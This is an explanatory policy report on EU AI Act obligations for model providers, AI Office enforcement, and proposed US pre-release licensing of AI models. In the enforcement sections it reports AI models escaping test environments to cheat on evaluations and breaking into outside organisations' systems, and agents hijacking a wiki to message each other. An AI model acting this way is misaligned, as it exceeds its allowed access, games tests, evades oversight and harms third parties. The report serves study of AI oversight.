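The provider writes the acceptance criteria, which can determine whether a model has to be fixed before release. In the earlier example, a lender refuses 20% of freelancers and 12% of comparable salaried applicants. Suppose a provider finds that gap of eight percentage points when it tests its model on simulated loan applications. It has to fix the model if it has set the largest acceptable gap at five points, but not if it has set it at ten. A safety margin of three points would lower the ten-point limit to seven and block the release, but the provider also chooses the margin.

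The Board of Veterans' Appeals used the same freedom to set itself a lenient standard, and a provider that has spent heavily on training may be tempted to do so too. In an open letter in November 2026, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify those claims, including figures for compute and test results (as summarised by Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

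One argument for letting providers set their own risk limits is that nobody else knows where to set them. The science of testing these models is young, and a limit fixed by law in 2025 might have been wrong within months. Providers must also justify their criteria in writing to the AI Office. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods, so methods that satisfied it last year may not be enough now. If a provider changes its framework, it must record what it changed and why.

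These constraints are real, and stronger than those the veterans' board worked under. But they govern how well a provider justifies its risk limits more than how much risk it accepts, and two providers could justify very different limits equally well. The AI Office could object to a lenient limit, and how often it does so will probably matter more than the Code's wording.

### Reports, outside evaluators and incidents

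The provider sets out its case for release in a Model Report, which describes the model, the tests and their results, and the safeguards and their limitations, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see how the model behaved as well as how it scored. The AI Office must have the report by the time of release, though it can let a provider acting in good faith deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. The provider does not need the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model.

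Evaluators who are financially independent of the provider must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than an earlier one that has already gone through the process. A provider is also exempt if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then take the missing evidence into account when it judges the risk. The outside evaluators have no veto, but the provider must explain whether and how their findings influenced its decision.

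After release, the provider monitors how people use the model. It also gives independent researchers free access, and it may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find if they follow certain rules. When the model has contributed to a serious incident, or the provider has good reason to suspect it, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | First report due within |
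|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider must analyse the root cause in later reports and submit a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

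### Where discrimination falls

Every signatory must assess four risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Discrimination is not among them, but it appears in an appendix, in a long list of examples under wider headings such as "risks to fundamental rights", along with privacy and freedom of expression.

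| | The four named risks | Discrimination, privacy and other listed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Must the provider consider it? | Yes | Yes, when compiling its list of possible risks |
| Must the provider treat it as systemic? | Always | Only if its own analysis finds that it is |
| Must the provider test for it and set a limit? | Yes, with measurable tiers | Only if it has found the risk to be systemic, and it may use other criteria if tiers do not suit |

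The provider's analysis depends largely on whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which is hard to show for bias. A weaker model might misread a freelancer's income even more often than an advanced one, because the error comes from a lack of ability. However, the Code lists "discriminatory bias" and unreliable performance as possible sources of systemic risk. A provider could also reason that lenders hand over such decisions only because the model is so capable, and that its capabilities therefore spread the error.

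Harmful manipulation can affect fundamental rights, for example when someone uses a model to exploit people because of their religion. However, misreading a bank statement is not manipulation.

### The dispute over the drafts

The first two drafts of the Code included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that providers should consider, Fortune (2025) reported. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks "for potential consideration", which the official summary described as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

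People who had negotiated the AI Act wrote in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president, that making the assessment of fundamental-rights risks voluntary "was never the intention" of the agreement. The digital rights organisation CDT made the legal case against voluntary assessment in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples.

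The drafters seem to have relied on the other half of the definition. In Tech Policy Press's reconstruction, they argued that human rights risks are not among the main risks that stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The text supports both readings because the definition combines a narrow cause with a broad set of effects. CDT's reading better matches what the legislators intended, since they named bias themselves. The drafters' reading explains why the same bias in a small model would not count as a systemic risk.

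In a joint letter that CDT (2025) also published, civil society groups pointed out that a provider that had not selected an optional risk could argue that it didn't need to share information about that risk with the companies building on its model. The lending software firm is one of those companies.

The final version of the Code, from July 2025, kept the list of four compulsory risks but strengthened the wording around it. Signatories "will draw upon" the examples, including non-discrimination, when they compile their lists, so they can no longer ignore those examples. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. The human rights group WITNESS called the result a significant step. A year later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing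 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) said that providers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights as well as the four compulsory risks. This does not change the Code, but the AI Office may look unfavourably on a provider that has never examined bias.

### The refused loan again

If the model behind the translator's refusal is above the threshold and its provider has signed the Code, the provider had to consider non-discrimination before release. A cautious company might have asked how its model treats people with irregular incomes, decided that lenders' reliance on the model made the risk systemic, and run the simulated applications described above. It would then have found the fault and had to decide whether that fault was acceptable.

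Another company could have concluded that the risk was not specific to advanced capabilities and run no such test. It would still have to describe in the Model Report how it identified risks, and the AI Office could ask why bias in lending was missing, but only if an official thought of the question. Officials are less likely to think of it when the people affected are freelancers, because EU law on discrimination in services mainly covers sex and racial or ethnic origin. The misreading would be easier to treat as discrimination if it disproportionately affected a group such as migrants, who may be more likely to work for themselves.

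The Article 53 documents could have helped the software firm. If they had shown that the provider trained and tested the model mostly on monthly salaries, a careful engineer might have tried the tool on some freelancers' statements before the firm sold it. A firm that never received the information it was due can complain to the European Commission through a channel the Commission has set up for companies that build on these models. However, Article 53 does not oblige the provider to run tests for the firm's benefit, so the documents may not contain the results the firm needs.

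After release, monitoring and incident reports might catch the fault. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a serious incident even if the provider never listed discrimination as a systemic risk. But the provider would learn of the breach only if the bank, the software firm or a journalist noticed the pattern and traced it to the model, and by then many people would have been refused loans.

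The model provider's duties do not cover mistakes that begin at the bank or the software firm. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, are better suited to these. The software firm will have to examine the data used to train or test its tool for bias, and the bank will have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before it starts using it. But the 2026 amendments postponed the main high-risk requirements for lending software to 2 December 2027, and the bank's assessment becomes compulsory on the same date. Until then, the rules for model providers apply without the part of the Act that deals most directly with biased lending.

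### One repair, and evidence in advance

If the provider finds the misreading and retrains the model, every product that moves to the new version benefits, even if the firm behind it had not noticed anything wrong. Firms that stay on an old version, or run their own copy of published weights, keep the fault until they switch.

The Code offers some protection against bad repairs. If a deliberate change to a model materially undermines the case for accepting its risks, the provider must complete a new assessment and update its report before releasing the change. A small adjustment to how the model uses income data might not trigger this requirement.

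The duties also produce evidence earlier than a complaint to the bank, which creates a record of one decision after the refusal. Before the model affects any applicant, the provider documents in its Model Report how it tested the model and what it found. It must keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations for at least ten years after release, so an investigator can check what the company knew if something goes wrong.

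The translator would see little of this. Providers publish only a summary of the report, with commercially sensitive details removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If the provider never treated bias as a systemic risk, there may be no test results on it. Repairing the model also does not reopen old refusals, so she would still have to ask the bank to reconsider hers.

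## How regulators can inspect and correct a model provider

The documents that model providers must write are useful to the AI Office only if its officials can obtain them, check them against the model, and make the company act on what they find. The European Commission has had legal powers to do this since 2 August 2026. Within about three weeks, it had used the mildest of these powers, a demand for information, on more than 30 companies. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed a harder case for regulators, in which a model had left its test environment during the company's own testing and got into other organisations' systems.

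### From dialogue to fines

Since the duties took effect in August 2025, the AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with providers to improve how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission calls these talks a "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers when the dialogues are not sufficient.

| Step | What can start it | Who decides | What the provider can do |
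|---|---|---|---|
| Technical dialogue | A question about compliance | AI Office | Explain its methods or change them |
| Information request (Article 91) | A need for information to judge compliance, or a reasoned request from the scientific panel | Commission | Hold the Commission to the stated purpose and legal basis |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a suspected systemic risk | AI Office, after consulting the member states' AI Board; the Commission requests access | Object to an outside expert who is not independent |
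| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Neglected duties, or a serious concern after an evaluation | Commission | Be heard first, or offer commitments |
| Fine (Article 101) | A suspected breach, or a refusal to cooperate with an earlier step | Commission | Answer the preliminary findings, see the file, go to court |

The Commission can request the documentation that the Act already requires and anything else it needs to judge compliance, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to a summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*.

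Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the powers in Articles 91 to 93 as designed to escalate, but the Commission can skip steps. It can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first requesting information. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures, including a ban on releasing a model, if the evidence at first sight points to a breach and there is a risk of serious damage. The power to order interim measures appears in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines.

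### Access to the model

Before August, officials got access to a new model only if the company agreed. In May, OpenAI offered the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as Newman and Figueiredo (2026) reported. Anthropic had made no such offer for its Mythos model, and Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

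Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. It can check compliance when a provider's answers to an information request leave gaps, and it can investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine.

The implementing regulation lets officials ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. They may also ask to inspect and change the system's internal state while it answers. They can ask for all the access the provider's own employees have, and more. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, because a company that saw the test questions could fix only the faults officials were looking for.

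The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, shares owners or staff with one, or has worked for the Commission before. This protects independence but narrows the choice of experts, because many people who know how to test advanced models have worked for the companies that build them.

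### What the Commission can order

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to require a provider to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and, for companies outside the EU, the appointment of a representative. The Commission can require measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. It can also require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These are all called requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined.

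Suppose officials learned that the model behind the translator's refused loan misreads irregular income. They could fairly easily make the provider disclose that weakness to the software firm. To order retraining as a risk measure, they would have to evaluate the model and show serious concern that the misreading was a systemic risk, which is hard to show for an error that weaker models also make. Under the text, withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate", but taking a model away from every customer because of one lending fault would probably not meet that standard.

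A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour. Commitments could get the translator's model repaired without years of argument about whether bias is systemic, but they could also be vague. If a provider breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen the case.

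### How a provider can contest a decision

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under the EU's general rules on product checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to appeal. Before acting, it must give the provider at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

Fines come with further safeguards. The Commission sends its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to answer in writing. The provider can then see the file, though only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

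The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, according to the regulation's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

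A model provider therefore has much fuller rights against the Commission than the translator has against her bank, because Article 22 gives her no right to respond to a draft decision or see the file.

### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

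A Commission spokesman told MLex that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. The Code of Practice had 21 signatories in September, so roughly ten or more of the recipients had probably not signed it. In May, Christoph had asked whether the AI Office would question providers routinely or wait for something to go wrong, and thought routine requests would reveal weak compliance before it became normal practice. By writing to so many companies at once, the AI Office mostly chose routine questioning, although the summer's incidents had already given it reasons to ask.

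*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the questions covered how providers protect their models, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission separately pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The reported subjects do not include discrimination. Questions about monitoring could reveal some of it, but only if a provider has been looking for it.

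OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

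Neither company had been penalised by early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings against both could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months is not long for a case of this kind. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

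### The testing incidents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a closed test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, mistaking them for part of the exercise.

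On 31 July, an official said both companies had informed the Commission of the first two cases before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The Commission was in talks with both companies by that day, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

OpenAI did not report a separate incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that the AI Act required a report and that OpenAI did not submit one. The reporting duty already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so OpenAI could argue that a penalty would be retroactive. The Commission could reply that the report was still missing in August.

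OpenAI's leadership knew of another case weeks before the public did. In the spring, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

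The Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, then confirmed that it had received an incident report and was "looking into it" (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026), but the Commission would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are a matter of days, though it is not certain that the takeover counts as one.

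Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like these. The July breach prompted a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous models (OECD, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation*, 2026).

### Does the AI Act reach a model still in testing?

The AI Act is product law. Many of its duties depend on "placing on the market", which means making a product available in the EU for the first time. It exempts research, testing and development before that point, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue on this basis that the Commission has no authority over what happened in their tests.

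The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus and that using the powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Gori compared this with EU product liability rules, which allow a manufacturer to argue that a product left its control against its will. For AI, Gori asked whether a company need only say it did not want an escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

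The Act supports the Commission's reading. The duty to notify the Commission of a model that will cross the compute threshold can arise before training has finished, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover models until their release. The exemption is also meant to protect experiments, and a model that enters a stranger's computers affects people who never agreed to take part in one. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not fit an escape well.

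Whether the exemption for testing applies may depend on which model escaped. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it should not cover an internal test of a model that customers can already use. One of the two models in the Hugging Face case was Sol, which Stan calls OpenAI's flagship.

Even if the duties apply during testing, the remedies are poorly suited to unreleased models. A provider can't withdraw or recall a model it has never released. The Commission could order the provider to reduce the risk, but only after an evaluation. It could also block the release as an interim measure, but that would not stop further internal testing. The provider might also challenge the interim measure, arguing that a procedural regulation cannot create a power the Act does not contain.

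Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin regards market restrictions as one of the Act's strongest tools, but told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. Pandit wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could demand, possibly including limits on internet access until a company solves its safety problems. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, thinks the powers are sufficient but that the AI Office lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

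The dispute would not affect an investigation into why the translator was refused, because the model that misread her income was already on the market. It matters more for severe risks, where the argument for advance oversight is strongest. If the Commission's powers begin only at release, it can't act on a model that causes harm during testing, and the rules on model providers prevent less than they appear to.

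### Who does the inspecting

Stan reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. Two days later, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official said the whole AI Office had 145 people, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Stan's 36 and the official's 38 probably refer to the same team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, put the number working on enforcement at about 35.

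Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. It comes from Pour Demain, one of the civil society groups that want the EU to verify providers' claims. The AI Office's 145 staff don't all count toward that number, because some of them do other work. To reach 160 on its own, the safety team would have to grow roughly fourfold. The safety and compliance teams together have 72 people, and the 38 extra posts that the Commission has proposed would bring the total to 110 if they all went to this work. Those posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Because Pour Demain is an advocacy group, its figure is better read as a target than as a measurement of how many people the work requires.

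The safety team looks small for the task, with 38 people, or little more than one for each company that received a request in August. The 2026 amendments have also put the AI Office in charge of many AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Touzet would concentrate the staff on the few companies with the most capable models, which seems sensible but would leave less staff time for a mid-sized model that many lenders use.

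Outside help makes up for some of this. The European Commission announced in August that the AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, to advise on scientific work that includes model testing. The AI Office has also invited bids for technical help, including the evaluation of AI agents. But Christoph thinks qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff.

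### What inspection can find and what it misses

Inspectors with access to a model can run comparisons that no loan officer could. Suppose they give it 1,000 invented bank statements from people with monthly salaries, then the same statements altered so that the same yearly income arrives at irregular intervals. Using the software firm's instructions and the bank's threshold, the tool refuses 120 applicants in the first set and 200 in the second. The timing of the income is almost the only possible explanation for the difference. The translator's complaint corrects one file, and even a bank that reverses ten such refusals does not know how many salaried applicants with equally good finances the tool would have refused.

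Inspectors can also read a company's internal test results to find out whether it knew about the fault before release. They can test the repaired model to see whether it now misreads someone else's income. They can investigate dangers that don't involve a decision about an individual. For example, nobody had an Article 22 claim over the breach at Hugging Face, because no one had used the model to decide anything about a person.

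So far, though, the Commission has relied heavily on what companies tell it. OpenAI and Anthropic told it about the July incidents, outside researchers uncovered the wiki takeover, and OpenAI filed no report on RubyGems. The threat of a fine for incorrect or incomplete answers should make companies more careful in answering formal requests than in writing voluntary papers. It helps less with incidents that officials have never heard of, because they don't know to ask about them. Complaints and whistleblowers may alert them to some of these incidents.

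The order of the steps adds to this dependence, because the AI Office must find the provider's information insufficient before it can check compliance under Article 92. Officials therefore start from the company's own account and must notice what it leaves out. Direct testing could give the AI Office an outside check on providers, as court appeals did for the US veterans' board, but the replies it is now assessing are also the companies' own accounts.

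A provider can also reply honestly and completely but leave out a fault it never looked for, such as the misreading of freelancers' bank statements. The first signs would then be in the bank's complaint files, which Article 22 does not require the bank to send to the AI Office.

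## Licensing models before release

In the EU, a provider can release a model while the AI Office is still reading its Model Report. Under a licensing law, the provider could not release the model until the authority had approved it.

No US federal law requires such approval either. But in early December 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills that would let the government decide whether a model can be released, and an earlier bill would require a permit even to work on advanced models.

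### From application to withdrawal

A licensing law has to define what needs permission. It can do this by training compute, as the AI Act does for its systemic-risk duties, by type of use, such as lending, or by the number of people affected. It also has to specify when permission is needed. A licence required only for release lets a developer train and test a model without permission, although the summer's incidents showed that a model can do harm during a test.

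The applicant then has to prove that the model meets the standard, and this burden matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a licence for the lending tool requires that its refusal rate for freelancers be at most five percentage points higher than for salaried workers with the same repayment record. The software firm tests it on 200 people from each group, and the tool refuses 30 freelancers (15%) and 24 salaried workers (12%). The measured gap is three points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +10 points.

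With these test results, a regulator could not prove a breach, because the true gap may well be under five points, and a firm could not prove compliance, because the gap may be nearly ten. The tool would therefore stay on sale if the regulator had the burden of proof, but be kept off the market if the firm did. If the measured gap stayed at three points, the firm would need about 2,240 people in each group to show that the true gap was below five.

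Rare harms take far more testing. If a model fails with probability p in each test, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives, for small p:

p ≈ 3/n

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, and even those prove little if real users behave differently from the testers.

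The developer can run the tests and submit the results, as drug companies do with clinical trials, or the authority can use its own staff or private testers. Developers know their models best but have an interest in getting the licence. Government testers have no such interest, but there may be too few of them, judging by the small size of the AI Office's safety team. The authority can also attach conditions to an approval, such as limiting the first release to vetted users or requiring reports of serious incidents.

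Developers change their models often, so the law must also say which changes need a new approval. US law already does this for high-risk medical devices. The manufacturer needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device, and again before making a change that affects its safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, manufacturers have also been able to get a plan for future changes approved, which suits software they retrain regularly. Without a similar option for AI models, a provider that found the misreading of freelance income might have to wait for permission to fix it.

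The FDA can withdraw a medical device's approval, or suspend it if there is a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm to health. In both cases it must first offer the manufacturer a hearing. An AI authority could do the same with a model that runs on the provider's own computers.

### Two early proposals

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed such an agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He thought criminal law and lawsuits would not cope with complex algorithms, and that a federal agency should have to approve some classes of them before they went on sale. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that there were adequate safeguards against misuse. The agency would also sort algorithms by risk and develop standards with industry, so most products would never need its approval.

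The comparison with drugs is weakest on "intended use". A drug trial tests whether a particular dose helps people with a particular disease. The model used in the translator's loan refusal can summarise bank statements, write software and do thousands of other things, and the company that released it may not have had lending in mind.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues turned the discussion to the most capable models. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why these models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is difficult to keep a released model from causing harm, and copies can spread quickly. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly through licensing.

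Much of this is now law in the EU, though without the licence requirement. The proposed standards, such as risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny and monitoring afterwards, closely resemble those in the Code of Practice for providers.

### Unlawful until justified

Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University and Frank Pasquale of Cornell made a broader proposal in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022). Governments presume that a company's AI is legal and investigate when they suspect wrongdoing. Malgieri and Pasquale wanted governments to presume the opposite, which they called "unlawfulness by default". Some developers would assess their own system's risk and certify the result. If the risk was high, they would have to get approval from a strict regulator, such as a data protection authority, before launching.

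The applicant would have to show that the system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) added that developers would have to show that their technology was not manipulative or unfair and had a lawful basis and purpose. An accurate system could therefore still fail. For example, a tool that correctly predicted which borrowers would tolerate high fees might be judged inappropriate.

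The proposed licence would differ from both the GDPR and the draft AI Act. The GDPR has general principles, including fairness, but does not require prior permission for high-risk processing. The draft Act required an assessment before sale, but only for a fixed list of uses, and it included no fairness principle or duty to publish the reasoning. Under the licence, a public authority would decide whether to grant it based on a written justification, which the developer would publish at least in summary. The authority would reconsider the risks from time to time, and the rules would apply even to systems that use no personal data.

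Malgieri and Pasquale base part of their case on the harm that can follow when a regulator acts late. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. They think the authority was right, but by then many people had come to depend on the products, and some were distressed to lose them. Blocking the products and leaving them in use both risked harm. Prior approval avoids that dilemma if the authority finds the problem in time. They also argue that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and that some wrongs are too serious for compensation to put right.

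In the lending example, the software firm would apply for the license, because it makes the high-risk product. To prove that the tool is accurate and doesn't discriminate, the firm would have to test it on people with different patterns of income, so it might well find the misreading before any bank did. It would probably need the model provider's help to understand or repair the fault. A provider that refused to help could lose the sale, which gives the firm more leverage than it has under the AI Act's documentation duties.

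Malgieri and Pasquale concede that the scheme may look unworkable when companies of every size use AI, and suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices. Licence fees could help pay for the regulator. One possible rule would require a developer to demonstrate fairness and accuracy once its system affects more than a million people. That threshold would exempt a lending tool with 200,000 applicants, and it would give up much of the benefit of acting first, because larger systems would be reviewed only after they had affected a million people.

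They intend the licence to complement lawsuits and audits, not to replace individual claims. They single out the GDPR's rights to contest a decision and obtain human involvement as existing safeguards.

### The 2023 Senate framework

The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, a short outline published in September 2023 by the Office of Sen. Blumenthal, a Democrat, with the Republican Josh Hawley, combined all of these protections. It called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants.

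Congress was also to ensure that companies could be held liable "through oversight body enforcement and private rights of action". A private right of action lets a person sue without waiting for a regulator. Victims could use it when a model breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other legally recognised harm. People would also be told when AI was used in a decision against them and have a right to human review.

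An American in the translator's position would have had a licensed model, a review at the bank and, if the refusal violated her civil rights, a claim against an AI company. A freelancer might have no such claim, because self-employment is not normally a protected characteristic. The outline also did not specify how the parts would fit together, such as whether a company could cite its licence as a defence in court.

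The senators' later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was narrower. It would have the Secretary of Energy set up a testing programme within 90 days, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported.

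### What the US government requires now

In the spring of 2026, the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that the White House had changed its position by June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an order by President Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

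Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), however, write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. The two descriptions are compatible if companies feel they cannot refuse a review or ignore its result, which is plausible for firms that sell to the government and want its goodwill. But such a practice lacks most of the defining features of a licence: a published standard, a deadline, a decision the company can appeal against, and a penalty for releasing the model without approval.

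A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen objected to relying on voluntary commitments, which it said "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the coalition's letter to Senate leaders in September (ARI, 2026). The same week, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. This suggests that senators shared the coalition's concern and that the government does not clearly have that power already.

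### The bills of December 2026

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), comes closest to a full licence. Hashim and colleagues report that a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its developer could release it. Private "independent verification organisations" would do the testing. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

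The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including use by the company's own staff. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This power is closer to a veto than a licence, because a model that has been through the tests could presumably be released if the Secretary did nothing.

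Its rules on internal use may only partly close the gap left by licensing models for release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the rules may not cover such a test because testing on a closed system may not count as deployment. Evaluators on the premises could at least see how the company had set up the test.

SAFE would also go further than other proposals by letting CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. They call SAFE the strongest of the current bills, but think its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. The Office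 of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes an earlier outline that reserved that power for a "serious and immediate danger" and also promised civil penalties and due process for companies.

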